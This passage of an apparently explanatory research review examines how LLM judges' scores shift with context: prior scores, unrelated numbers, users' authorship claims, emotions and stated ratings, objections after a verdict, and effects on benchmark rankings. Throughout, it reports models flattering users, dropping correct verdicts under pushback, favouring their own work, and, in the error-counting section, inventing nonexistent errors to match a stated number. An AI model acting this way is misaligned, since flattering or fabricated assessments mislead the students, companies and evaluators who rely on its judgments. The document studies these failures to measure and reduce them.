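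The warning worked better in a test on 441 messages from a company's compliance system, where the judge labelled each message compliant, drifting or prohibited instead of giving it a score. People had already labelled the messages, and an older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 relabelled those 222. It corrected 48 in a fresh session and 51 when the prompt described the task as a revision, but only 25 when the prompt also contained the classifier's wrong label.

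The classifier had labelled the other 219 messages correctly, so the researchers attached a randomly chosen wrong label to each. GPT-4.1 labelled 167 of these messages correctly in a fresh session, but only 150 when it saw the wrong label. It switched to the wrong label on 17 of the original 167. With the warning, it got 163 right whether or not it saw a wrong label. With step-by-step reasoning, the number fell from 149 to 137, and the data are too uncertain to say whether reasoning reduced the effect.

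### High scores and irrelevant numbers

Two additions to the main experiment would help identify the cause. The first is to include high earlier scores as well as low ones. If ratings fell after both, rather than moving towards the earlier score, the judge would be reacting to the rest of the metadata. The second is to put an unrelated number, such as an order number, in the same position. If an order number of 1 lowered the rating and an order number of 5 raised it, that would be anchoring of the kind Tversky and Kahneman produced with their wheel. If only scores had this effect, the judge would be using them as evidence.

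*Don't Look at the Numbers* (Shalankin, 2026) tested both low and high numbers. It printed "Rate this image as X/10" on 700 street photographs, with six values of X from 0 to 10, and asked six models to rate each picture's visual appeal. The printed numbers both lowered and raised ratings. MiniCPM-V-4's ratings fell by 1.93 points when the picture carried a 0 and rose by 1.04 when it carried an 8. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered without reasoning first, it gave every picture marked 2, 4, 6 or 8 exactly the printed score.

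That looks more like obedience than anchoring, because the printed text is an instruction. But "Score: X/10" and "Another person rated this X/10" also shifted ratings. Of the four wordings Shalankin tried on three models, the plain score had the largest effect and the other person's rating generally had the smallest. If the models had used the ratings sensibly as evidence, one with a stated source should have shifted their scores at least as much as an unexplained number.

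The printed numbers shifted ratings by an average of 2.09 points, about as much as the worst damage to the picture. The heaviest blur, which left the photographs almost unrecognisable, lowered ratings by 2.15 points. Shalankin describes the effect of the printed numbers as 2.5 times that of severe damage, but that figure is based on an average shift of 0.85 points from several kinds of damage, some of them moderate.

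In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) used 98 health research papers that specialists had scored from 1 to 4. For each paper, they gave three open-weight models each of the four possible scores as guidance. The correlation between the supplied score and the model's own was 0.32. The two matched in 31.9% of cases, but a model that ignored the guidance would have matched in 25%, because one of the four supplied scores would always equal its own. The supplied score therefore influenced the models, but they did not often copy it.

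Preiss and Yang also gave the models the specialists' own score, rounded to a whole number. In the setting they analysed most closely, this corrected 31 of 68 ratings that had been too low and 38 of 82 that had been too high, or 46% in both cases. Some of these ratings might have changed anyway, but the models showed no sign of lowering ratings more readily than raising them.

An earlier score can also belong to a different piece of work. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) added a reference answer with a stated score to the judge's prompt. Several judges tended to give similar scores to the answer they were marking when the reference score was between 1 and 4, but not when it was 5. This is assimilation, whereas Chen and colleagues found contrast after relevant and irrelevant passages. This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number either,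 because a reference answer that deserves a 2 is also worse than one that deserves a 4.

Tests with irrelevant numbers have mostly used factual questions. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) put a sentence about a slot machine before 100 questions, each with nine possible numerical answers. The control version replaced the slot machine's number with a string of Xs of the same length, so the rest of the sentence couldn't cause a difference. Low numbers lowered the average answer and high numbers raised it, by 14% and 20% of the range of possible answers for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only 6% and 2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

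Unrelated numbers generally affect larger models less than related numbers do. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 60 questions in two steps, first asking whether the answer was above or below a given number and then asking for an estimate. For 40 other questions, they only mentioned an unrelated number, again from a slot machine. They counted GPT-4o as anchored on 37% of the two-step questions and 13% of the others. For Qwen3-235B in its reasoning mode, the figures were 33% and 5%. Across both kinds of question, the models' rates ranged from 22% to 61%.

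Even the low figures for unrelated numbers may be too high, because Huang and colleagues counted any change in the answer that was large enough and statistically significant, including a change away from the number. The questions in the two groups also differed, so the comparison between them is only approximate.

A rating experiment could borrow its design from Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. Jhang's prompts present the same number either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as information from a reliable source. The number is the true answer multiplied or divided by 1.5, and the models include GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. For each source, an index measures the pull:

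$$AI = \frac{\ln(\text{estimate}_{\text{high}}) - \ln(\text{estimate}_{\text{low}})}{\ln(\text{number}_{\text{high}}) - \ln(\text{number}_{\text{low}})}$$

An index of 0 means the number had no effect, and 1 means the estimate followed it completely. Subtracting the index for the random generator from the index for the reliable source shows how well a model distinguishes information from noise. For ratings on a fixed scale, the index would need to use plain differences instead of logarithms, and the reliable source could be an earlier examiner.

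None of these experiments compares high, low and irrelevant numbers in the same metadata while a judge scores text against a rubric. Based on the results for pictures and research papers, high earlier scores would likely raise ratings, so the number likely explains at least part of the drop in the main experiment, but those results don't show how much.

### Where anchoring arises inside a model

Anchoring changes the probabilities from which a model draws its answer. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) calculated the probability that each of six small open models gave to every answer from 0% to 100% on questions about countries in the United Nations. A higher number in the prompt usually raised the average of the distribution, though the size of the increase varied greatly between models.

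Huang and colleagues used activation patching to find where this happens. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one, then copied internal values from the normal run into the corrupted run, one place at a time. If copying a value restores the normal answer, that part of the model carries information the answer depends on. On ten questions, the values for the anchoring number mattered only before the middle of the model's 32 layers. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow and that later reasoning can dilute it.

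The location depends on the model. With a related method, Owusu and colleagues also found the effect mainly in the earlier layers of Llama models, but in the middle and later layers of Qwen models. Within each model, about two thirds of the most important connections for low numbers were also among the most important for high ones. If judges process earlier scores in the same way, a model whose ratings fall after a 1 should also give higher ratings after a 5. This is an extrapolation, because the study used multiple-choice questions about facts.

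Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, found that less confident models were more susceptible to anchoring, whether or not their answers were right. Temkit's results on yes-or-no verdicts are consistent with this, because earlier judgments had the largest effect on items where a model's answers already varied between fresh sessions. This suggests that an earlier score would matter most for essays that the judge is unsure how to score.

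### When the judge finds reasons to fit the number

A judge that adopts a supplied number may also produce evidence for it. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026), six models looked for language errors in 123 short passages, each containing three to seven errors. The prompt stated an exact number of errors, either two too many or two too few. When the stated number was the higher of the two, a difference of four, the reported number rose by 3.28 to 3.74 for two GPT and two Claude models, but by only 0.14 and 0.21 for two Gemini models.

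Yang describes a passage with four errors. GPT-4o found one of them when the prompt did not state a number. When the prompt claimed there were six, GPT-4o repeated that error and added five unsupported ones, including nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks. In a follow-up on 83 passages, stating the true number raised a score for correct counting by 0.22 on average, but raised a score for correct edits by only 0.04. The stated number mostly helped the models report the right number of errors and did little to help them find the errors.

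Yang acknowledges that the design can't separate anchoring from obedience. A prompt that says a text has exactly six errors is close to an order to list six. The Gemini models shifted little, but this isn't clear evidence of resistance, because they reported too few errors under every condition.

Preiss and Yang found a similar change in written reviews. When the specialists' score corrected a rating that had been too low, the new review usually contained more praise and less criticism than the old one. So a teacher who checks the judge's comments for the influence of an earlier mark may find a plausible case for the new score but no sign of that influence.

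### Is it a mistake to use an earlier score?

A genuine earlier score is evidence about the work. If two equally accurate raters with independent errors give a text 4.2 and 2.0, the best estimate is the average, 3.1. A judge that would have given the text 4.2 should therefore lower its score by 1.1 points after learning of the other rater's 2.0. The random scores in the main experiment averaged about 2, and no judge's average fell by more than 0.71. By this standard, the judges gave the earlier score too little weight.

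There are good reasons for giving it less weight than that. The metadata described the text as a revision, so the earlier score presumably belonged to a previous draft, and the new draft may be better. The earlier score may also come from the same model, which will tend to repeat its errors. If two equally accurate ratings have an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the error variance of their average is:

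$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

Averaging a new score with an earlier one halves the error variance if their errors are independent, but reduces it by only 5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.9.

As with randomly chosen user opinions, the judges had no information showing that the earlier scores were random, so being influenced by them wasn't necessarily irrational. Kapetanovic and colleagues accept this and say their findings concern the independence of the ratings, not a tendency to follow clearly meaningless numbers. Following a correct score helps. In Preiss and Yang's study, supplying the specialists' score raised Llama 3.1 405B's exact agreement with them from 64% to 84%. Even a wrong number can help if the judge would be further off without it. In Yang's passages, GPT-5.4 reported an average of 7.3 errors too many when the prompt gave no number, but was off by exactly two when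 the prompt overstated the number by two.

The compliance test can't show whether including earlier labels does more harm than good, because the researchers attached only wrong labels. In fresh sessions, GPT-4.1 labelled 215 of the 441 messages correctly, and the old classifier had labelled 219 correctly. On the 100 messages where exactly one of them was right, it was the classifier 52 times. There was therefore no reason to trust GPT-4.1's labels over the classifier's. In ordinary use, the classifier's 219 correct labels would also have appeared in the prompt, and they might have prevented enough mistakes to make up for the 23 lost corrections.

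However, a company that pays for a second check wants it to catch the first one's errors. A judge that follows the earlier label will miss many of them, even if it is just as accurate overall. Averaging the two scores would also count the earlier one twice, as with the teacher's 9. In both cases, the user should leave the earlier score out of the prompt.

If a previous score has to stay in the prompt and the model is told to ignore it, any remaining influence is an error. GPT-4.1's rating of the summary fell by 0.46 points despite that instruction. On the compliance messages, the score had no measurable effect on average, with an uncertainty of about five percentage points in either direction.

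## Do scores move towards the user's own assessment?

Models' assessments usually move towards the user's, but most of the evidence comes from written comments and yes-or-no verdicts. In the few experiments with numeric scores, the shifts ranged from almost nothing to about a quarter of the scale, depending on the model and what the user said.

A user can reveal an opinion by claiming to have written the work, by saying that they like it or feel distressed, by stating a rating, or by objecting once they see the score. One of these cues may have no effect on a model's scores while another has a strong effect. Wednesday's remark, "I'd give it a 9", states a rating and also implies that the user likes the work. A student who says the same about their own essay is also claiming authorship.

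### Authorship and liking

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had five AI assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. They then repeated each request with an added sentence in which the user said they liked the piece, disliked it, had written it or had not written it. GPT-4 was used to judge whether the new comment was more positive than the original. Comments usually became more positive when the user said they liked or had written the piece, and more negative when the user said they disliked it.

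*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) repeated this test on a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, both with and without an instruction to put accuracy before agreement and judge claims on their merits. The table shows how often the added sentence made the comment more positive, excluding ties. A sentence with no effect would give 50%.

| User's statement | No extra instruction | Instruction to be objective |
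|---|---|---|
| "I really like" | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| "I wrote" | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write" | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike" | 2.2% | 7.1% |

Liking had a stronger effect than authorship. Denying authorship changed little, so the comments users get by default are probably close to what they would get for someone else's work. The instruction removed about two thirds of the effect of liking and half of the effect of authorship, but only a tenth of the effect of disliking. The effect of disliking may have persisted because the instruction also encouraged the model to point out problems, which a user who dislikes a piece wants to hear.

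These percentages measure how often the comments became warmer, but not by how much. A model that added one kind phrase to every comment would reach 100%, even if its score out of 10 would have stayed the same. It is also unclear how much the warmth affects the user's work. In a second study by Naveed and Fain, 198 people revised two short emails using feedback from versions of the model given different instructions. On a scale from 0 to 5, the emails improved by 0.34 points with the objective version and 0.29 with the ordinary one, and their final quality did not differ significantly. But the emails were easy to write, so better feedback had little room to help.

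Two experiments measured the effect of authorship on numeric scores, although neither named the user as the author. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models selected story elements from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles, then scored the selections from 1 to 7. Since all the sentences came from the list, the models couldn't recognise an author by writing style. A selection scored 0.43 points higher on average when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when the prompt attributed it to "another language model". It made no difference who had really made the selection.

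All ten judges favoured selections labelled as their own, but in different ways. Compared with unlabelled scores, Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own by 0.28 points and hardly changed the others. GPT-5.5 barely changed its scores for work labelled as its own and lowered the others by 0.34 points. Chae and colleagues repeated the test on research proposals, scored from 1 to 10. The judge's own label raised the overall score by 0.20 points but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12, so the label did not simply make the judges more generous.

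This bias matters when a user asks a chatbot to score an answer that the same chatbot wrote earlier in the conversation. We can't infer from it how the score changes when a student says "I wrote this". The claim might raise the score, because the chatbot is addressing the author, or lower it, because the chatbot didn't write the work.

Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, tested three models that return a score or a choice without writing any text. Labelling a text as written by a human instead of an AI changed its score by at most 1.6% of the scale. These labels had a much larger effect on some choices between two texts. When one summary was labelled as human-written and the other as AI-written, swapping the labels changed 39.5% of the choices made by one model, Clef Flash. The scores and choices came from different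 sets of texts, but the contrast suggests that changes in verdicts are a poor guide to the size of shifts in scores.

### Distress and other emotions

People often tell chatbots about their feelings before asking for an opinion. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Seven models first commented on the actions of "the narrator" in each post, then received the same post as a message from the user. GPT-4.1 labelled each reply by whether it implied that the writer of the post was in the wrong, so the labels record a position rather than a score.

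Llama 3.3 criticised the narrator of 175 posts but dropped the criticism when replying to the user in 81 of those cases (46.3%). It added criticism in its reply for only one of the other 25 posts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of dropped criticism, at 52 of 188 cases (27.7%).

Some of that difference may come from what the requests asked for rather than from a tendency to please the user. The first request asked for a comment on the narrator's actions, while the second contained only the post. A sympathetic reply that passed no judgment counted as withheld criticism, even though the user message didn't ask for one. A judge that receives a rubric and has to return a score differs because it is explicitly asked to judge.

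The test of emotions avoids this problem because it compares two replies to the same user message. For one of them, the system prompt, the background instructions that come before a conversation, also described how the user had been feeling lately. This raised the share of dropped criticism by an average of 12.9 percentage points when the user had been lonely, 10.3 when distressed and 7.8 when joyful. The increase for joy suggests that much of the effect comes from mentioning any emotion at all. The system prompt had only a modest effect on Claude, but the share rose by 16 points when users described their own distress in the conversation.

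On 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions, a user's negative emotions mostly made models avoid taking a position. When the user had been angry, the share of GPT-4o's disagreements that turned into neutral replies rose by 63 percentage points. A judge that must return a number can't avoid the question this way. It might give a score near the middle of the scale instead, or the effect might disappear, but Li and colleagues did not test numeric scores.

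### Stated ratings

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, an earlier judge's score lowered most models' ratings. A user's stated rating resembles such a score, but it also indicates what the user wants to hear. The most direct numeric evidence concerns moral judgments. *The Moral Cost of Agreement* (Zhou, Littlejohn and colleagues, 2026) used 25 short AI-generated stories in which someone breaks a rule for an understandable reason, such as a financial analyst who uses unapproved software because he believes it reduces errors. Three versions of GPT-5.4 rated each story from −5 ("not ok") to +5 ("ok"), 33 times with no user opinion and 33 times with each of four user ratings.

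The extreme ratings, −5 and +5, came with a claim of clear consensus. The moderate ones, −2 and +2, came with the remark "I can see some justification within this". The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the words around it.

Zhou and colleagues measured the movement towards the user's rating as:

$$\psi = |B - T| - |I - T|$$

Here $B$ is the average score without the user's opinion, $I$ is the average score with it, and $T$ is the user's rating. Suppose a story scores 1 without an opinion and −1 after the user rates it −5. The distance to the user's rating falls from 6 to 4, so $\psi$ is 2. A negative $\psi$ means the score ended up further from the user's rating than it began.

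The measure has two flaws. First, it can't exceed the original distance between the model's score and the user's. On five stories about fairness, the smallest model, GPT-5.4 nano, gave an average score of −4.19, which fell to −5 when the user said −5. The model adopted the user's rating completely, but $\psi$ was only 0.81, compared with 2 in the example above, where the score moved only a third of the way. Second, if the model already agrees with the user, any change makes $\psi$ negative.

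Second, $\psi$ can count overshooting the user's rating as resistance. If a score rises from 0 to 5 after the user rates the work 2, the distance grows from 2 to 3 and $\psi$ is −1, even though the user's praise raised the score. This can happen only with the moderate ratings, because no score can go beyond −5 or +5.

An alternative is the share of the distance that the score covers:

$$w = \frac{I - B}{T - B}$$

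This is the same weight as in the simple model of anchoring. It is 1/3 in the first example, 1 for nano's fairness stories and 2.5 for the overshoot. But when $B$ is close to $T$, the denominator is tiny and random variation can produce almost any value, so it is safer to start from the average scores. The table shows them for all 25 stories, after using the other results to correct two misprinted baselines.

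| Model | No opinion | User says −5 | User says −2 | User says +2 | User says +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1.56 | −2.76 | −1.63 | −0.28 | −1.47 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −1.50 | −4.10 | −2.03 | +0.51 | −1.31 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | −3.26 | −4.93 | −2.12 | −2.34 | −3.51 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that negative opinions influenced the models more consistently than positive ones. The table supports this for the extreme ratings, where a −5 lowered the averages by 1.2 to 2.6 points and a +5 changed them by no more than about a quarter of a point. But moderate approval (+2) raised all three averages by 0.9 to 2.0 points.

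The paper understates how far the full GPT-5.4 model's scores move towards the user's rating, apparently because of a calculation error. When the user says +5, no score can overshoot, so $\psi$ must equal $I - B$. The published values for this model have the opposite sign in all five groups of stories, as if the user had said −5. The values for +2 likewise fit a rating of −2. The paper therefore reports a reliable movement towards +2 in only one group, although the average score rose by 1.0 to 2.2 points in four of the five.

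A +5 had little effect even though the scores had plenty of room to rise. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training may make models more willing to become cautious than permissive. Another possible reason is that the claim was implausible. Every story describes someone breaking a rule, and a model that treats the user's opinion as evidence should give little weight to a "clear consensus" that this is entirely fine.

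Testing stories that most people approve of would help to decide between these explanations. If implausibility is the reason, a −5 should have little effect on their scores. The existing data provide only weak, mixed evidence. The full model scored the five stories about authority at +1.52 on average, and a −5 lowered this by only 0.62 points. But GPT-5.4 mini also gave these stories a slightly positive average score, which fell by 3.77 points, the largest drop in the experiment.

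Scores can rise even when the user's comment is negative. When the user rated the behaviour −2 and said that it was still not acceptable, nano's average rose from −3.26 to −2.12. Nano may have moved towards the user's number, or it may have responded to the remark about "some justification". The +2 comment contained the same remark, so comparing the two helps separate these explanations. For each one-point increase in the user's rating between −2 and +2, the average score rose by 0.34 points for the full model and 0.64 for mini, but fell by 0.05 for nano. The remark alone could therefore explain nano's response to the moderate ratings, while the other two models also responded to the number or the stated verdict.

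Ratings from other people can shift scores too. Agrawal and Mamidi told three models that previous readers had rated a text either high or low. The gap between the two conditions ranged from 3.0% to 21.2% of the scale across models and tasks, while repeating an identical request changed a score by no more than 1.4% on average. The largest gap, equivalent to 1.9 points on a scale from 1 to 10, occurred when Perplexity Decider scored how funny edited headlines were. This model had shown no variation when it scored the same text again, so a model whose scores are perfectly repeatable can still be influenced by other people's opinions.

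Readers' opinions are good evidence of whether a joke is funny, so some of this influence may be reasonable. It was more clearly a failure when the models chose the funnier of two texts, because the prompt told them to judge only the texts and said that the reader feedback was separate. Perplexity Decider still changed its choice on 40.4% of pairs when Agrawal and Mamidi replaced a claim that 80% of readers preferred one text with a claim that 20% did.

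None of these experiments had users rate their own work. Direct tests of this appear to be very rare, although students who ask a chatbot to mark their essays must often include their own ratings. An experimenter could adapt the earlier test, in which the user's rating is randomly set to 3 or 9, by attributing the rating sometimes to the author and sometimes to a stranger. If the rating had a larger effect when attributed to the author, the model would be giving extra weight to the author's opinion, though it might do so because authors know their work well. Moral ratings can't replace this test, because essays usually come with a rubric, which leaves less room for opinion.

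### Objections after the score

A user can also wait for the score and then dispute it. Sharma and colleagues disputed assistants' answers to factual questions by replying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The assistants often abandoned correct answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, ran a similar test on models acting as judges. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, at temperature 0, each chose the better of two chatbot answers for 100 pairs, rather than scoring them. Repeating the request changed only 2 of the 200 verdicts, and asking the judge in neutral terms to reconsider changed none. The researchers then argued for the rejected answer by expressing doubt, citing experts who disagreed or giving reasons. This reversed 49% of the verdicts overall, and the appeal to experts reversed 74%.

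Because these challenges always opposed the verdict and there were only two answers, they can't show whether the judge was following the user's suggestion or merely losing confidence in its own choice. Either would make it switch to the other answer. Dutta and Moharir therefore ran a second test in which they chose the answer to argue for independently of the verdict. About half of the challenges now supported the answer the judge had already picked, and only 19.4% of the verdicts changed.

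To measure steering, they compared how often the judge's final verdict matched the answer $t$ named in the challenge with how often it matched the same answer after neutral reconsideration:

$$DS = P(\text{verdict after challenge} = t) - P(\text{verdict after neutral request} = t)$$

Steering was −0.018, so the challenges did not move verdicts towards the named answer overall. This is surprising, because if opposing challenges still reversed 49% of verdicts and supportive ones reversed none, about 24% of all verdicts would change, all towards the named answer, and steering would be about +0.24.

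Assuming that neutral requests again changed nothing, the shares of verdicts that moved towards and away from the named answer must add up to the published 19.4% and differ by the published 1.8 percentage points. So 8.8% of verdicts moved towards the named answer and 10.6% moved away from it. The judges changed their verdicts about as often when the challenge supported the verdict as when it opposed it. One possible reason is that a message expressing doubt or citing experts' disagreement implies that the verdict was wrong, whichever answer it names.

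In the second test, challenges that opposed the verdict reversed it only about 18% of the time, compared with 49% in the first, although both tests used the same three kinds of challenge. The 49% is therefore an uncertain guide to how often a dissatisfied user could reverse a verdict. The lack of net steering doesn't prevent such reversals, because a user who dislikes a verdict between two answers only needs the judge to change it. A score from 1 to 10 could change in either direction, so the direction of the challenge would matter more.

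The judges' stated confidence did little to predict which verdicts they would reverse. It was at least 70 out of 100 for every verdict, including those they later reversed. Disagreement between the two models was a better predictor. After opposing challenges, the judges reversed 75% of verdicts on the pairs where GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had initially disagreed, and 43% on the others.

A model can keep its answer under one kind of objection and change it under another. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) had eleven recent models decide whether the behaviour in 240 short moral stories was wrong or acceptable. After each answer, the user either stated the opposite opinion or disputed the answer without offering an opinion. The researchers measured the effect of the objection as the difference in how often the model changed its answer with the objection and without it, keeping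 everything else the same.

| Model | Effect of a fairly confident opposing opinion | Effect of a hedged dispute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 points | +4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 points | +4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 points | +21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 points | +15.2 points |

Across ten of the models, the average rank correlation between the effects of opposing opinions and the effects of disputes was −0.01. How easily an opposing opinion moves a model is therefore almost useless for predicting how it reacts to a dispute. A company that tests its judge only with "Are you sure?" could miss a strong tendency to adopt users' opinions.

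Both kinds of objection had much larger effects on borderline stories, those on which a model's own answers had varied when Huang and Zhang asked it repeatedly. The effect of the opposing opinion was about 40 percentage points larger on these stories than on those where the model had always given the same answer. On Claude Sonnet 5's ten borderline stories, the effect was 91.7 points. An average over a whole set of essays could therefore hide a large effect on the few borderline ones. But stories on which a model's answers had never varied also matter, because there are so many of them. They accounted for about half of the total effect on the three models that opinions influenced most.

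The effects also depended on the form of the reply. Asking for a yes or no instead of a free reply weakened the effect of disputes more than that of opinions, and pressure from the user shifted answers towards "no". Huang and Zhang did not ask for numeric scores, so it is risky to assume that a judge that scores essays would react in the same way.

### When should an objection change a score?

Users are sometimes right, and a judge that never revised a score could not correct its mistakes. As with any other context, an objection justifies a new score if it contains information about the work or the standard. A student might point out, for example, that the judge missed a source in the third paragraph. Saying that they worked hard would not justify a new score unless the rubric rewards effort.

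"Are you sure?" on its own contains almost no information, but it can still be a reason to check again. Huang and Zhang saw models both check and give in on arithmetic problems with known answers. Under pressure, one model redid the calculation and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. Counting changed answers would not distinguish between the two models.

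Whether revision improves accuracy depends on how often the objections are right. Let $q$ be the share of objections that are right, $f_w$ the share of wrong answers that the model corrects after a right objection, and $f_c$ the share of correct answers that it abandons after a wrong one. If users object to every answer, accuracy changes by:

$$q f_w - (1 - q) f_c$$

In Dutta and Moharir's first test, the judges' original verdicts matched human preferences in 68% of the cases with a human label, so the opposing challenges were right in 32%. The judges corrected 54% of their wrong verdicts but also abandoned 45% of their correct ones. Agreement with people therefore fell by about 13 percentage points (0.68 × 0.45 − 0.32 × 0.54). Dutta and Moharir report that 64% of the reversals with a human label were harmful. If judges revise at these rates, agreement improves only when more than about 45%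 of challenges are right.

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) compared different ways of presenting an objection. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions and selected cases where another model had given a different answer and exactly one of the two answers was right. They then presented the other model's answer either as a reply from the user or side by side with the original for the model to compare. The last column of the table gives the value of $q$ at which revision neither helps nor harms.

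| Form of the objection | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Share of objections that must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both arguments side by side | 31.1% | 55.7% | 36% |
| Full argument as the user's reply | 45.2% | 66.4% | 41% |
| "Are you sure?" with the other answer | 42.5% | 64.5% | 40% |
| "The answer should be C" | 75.7% | 92.9% | 45% |

The flat assertion was by far the most persuasive, although it gave no reasons. If half of the objections are right, the assertion still improves accuracy by about 9 percentage points, and the side-by-side comparison improves it by 12. If only a fifth are right, the assertion lowers accuracy by 42 points and the comparison lowers it by 14. Kim and Khashabi recommend presenting both answers in a new session, which makes the model less likely to give in merely because a user has objected. Of the eight models, only GPT-4o mini adopted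 the other answer more often in the comparison.

The quality of the arguments had some effect on whether the models changed their answers. In a sample of 319 cases where the user replied with a full argument, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the model's original argument and the user's argument out of 25. On average, the user's argument scored 0.9 points higher than the model's when the model changed its answer, and 2.6 points lower when it did not. The scores varied widely within each group, so the better argument did not reliably win.

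Instructions can make a model more resistant to pushback, but a judge also needs to accept good corrections. After a user repeatedly argued against its answers to factual questions, GPT-5.4 mini ended with 59.6% correct without special instructions and 81.9% with Naveed and Fain's instruction to be objective. The user in this test supported incorrect or alternative answers, so a model that never changed its answers would also have done well. Testing whether the model still accepts good corrections requires a user whose objections are right.

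Students rarely complain that a score is too high, so revising only the scores they dispute can push the average up, even if every revision is correct. Suppose a third of essays score one point too low, a third are correct and a third score one point too high. The average error is zero. If every student with a low score objects and the judge corrects only those errors, the scores are then a third of a point too high on average. If only some of those students object, the others are left with lower scores than equally good classmates. To avoid this, a school would have to recheck some of the scores that nobody disputed.

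## When do shifting scores change benchmark rankings and pass-or-fail decisions?

People usually use a judge's scores to decide things like which of two chatbots is better or whether a student passes. An unstable score does no harm if the decision stays the same. Whether the decision changes depends on how well the errors average out over many items and how equally they affect everything being compared. Researchers have mostly studied this by changing the judge or repeating the request, not by changing the conversation. The same arithmetic applies when the conversation changes, but the effects may be larger or smaller.

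### Which errors average out?

Suppose a judge scores two chatbots' answers to the same 500 questions, and its score for each answer varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the errors are independent, each chatbot's average has a standard error of 0.5/√500, or 0.022 points. The gap between the two averages has a standard error of 0.032 points, so run-to-run variation is very unlikely to reverse a real gap of 0.2 points.

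If a conversation's context raises every score a judge gives by 0.4 points, averaging over more questions doesn't reduce the shift. When the judge scores two chatbots in that context, both averages rise by 0.4 and the gap between them doesn't change. But suppose chatbot A averages 7.2 and chatbot B averages 7.0 in fresh sessions. If B's developer scores only B in the context that raises scores, B averages 7.4 and appears to beat A.

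Updating the judge between two rounds of scoring has the same effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, scores fell by 133 points when the judge changed from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, which is 0.74 standard deviations of the human marks. Calibrating each version on 100 human-marked essays removes this false decline on average, but the correction could still be off by up to about 13 points out of 1,000 in any one school.

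Item-specific shifts average out only if they are unrelated to which system wrote the answer. Random shifts with a standard deviation of 0.8 would typically move an average over 500 questions by only 0.04. But if something in the conversation makes the judge score short answers higher, and B's answers are shorter, B gains on most questions. An average gain of 0.3 would put B ahead, 7.3 to 7.2, even though the judge scored both chatbots in the same context. Adding questions doesn't remove this error, or the similar one that occurs when a judge becomes stricter during a long conversation and scores all of A's answers before B's.

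Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe a statistical model that can separate these shifts. They use it to compare graders, but the context can take the grader's place:

$$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{context}} + \beta_{\text{system}} + \beta_{\text{item}} + \beta_{\text{context}\times\text{system}} + \beta_{\text{context}\times\text{item}}$$

Here $\phi$ is a position on a hidden scale, which a set of thresholds converts into a score. The term $\beta_{\text{context}}$ is the shift shared by all systems, and $\beta_{\text{context}\times\text{system}}$ is the part that differs between systems and can change their order. In a simulated example, Krippendorff's alpha between human and model graders was below zero. The humans graded more generously, and removing that difference raised alpha substantially. There was little sign that the graders disagreed about particular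 items, so a very low alpha doesn't show that a ranking is wrong.

### Rotating the judges

Real judges show both kinds of shift. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered the 80 two-part questions of MT-Bench and then scored all the answers, including their own, from 1 to 10. The table shows the average scores for two of the models.

| Judge | Gemini 3 Flash's answers | GPT-5.2's answers | Gemini's lead |
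|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 7.91 | +0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.98 | 8.81 | +0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.68 | 8.49 | +0.19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.88 | 9.71 | +0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.20 | 8.67 | −0.47 |

Some judges scored almost two points higher than others, but four judges gave Gemini nearly the same lead over GPT-5.2. The more generous judges raised both models' scores by about the same amount, so the gap barely changed. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, reversed the order by scoring its own answers higher than Gemini's.

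Zhu and colleagues divide the variance of a model's average score into four parts. With $n$ questions, $m$ answers to each question, and $K$ judges drawn from a panel of $K_{\text{tot}}$, it is:

$$\text{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{nm} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{nmK} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{K}\cdot\frac{K_{\text{tot}}-K}{K_{\text{tot}}-1}$$

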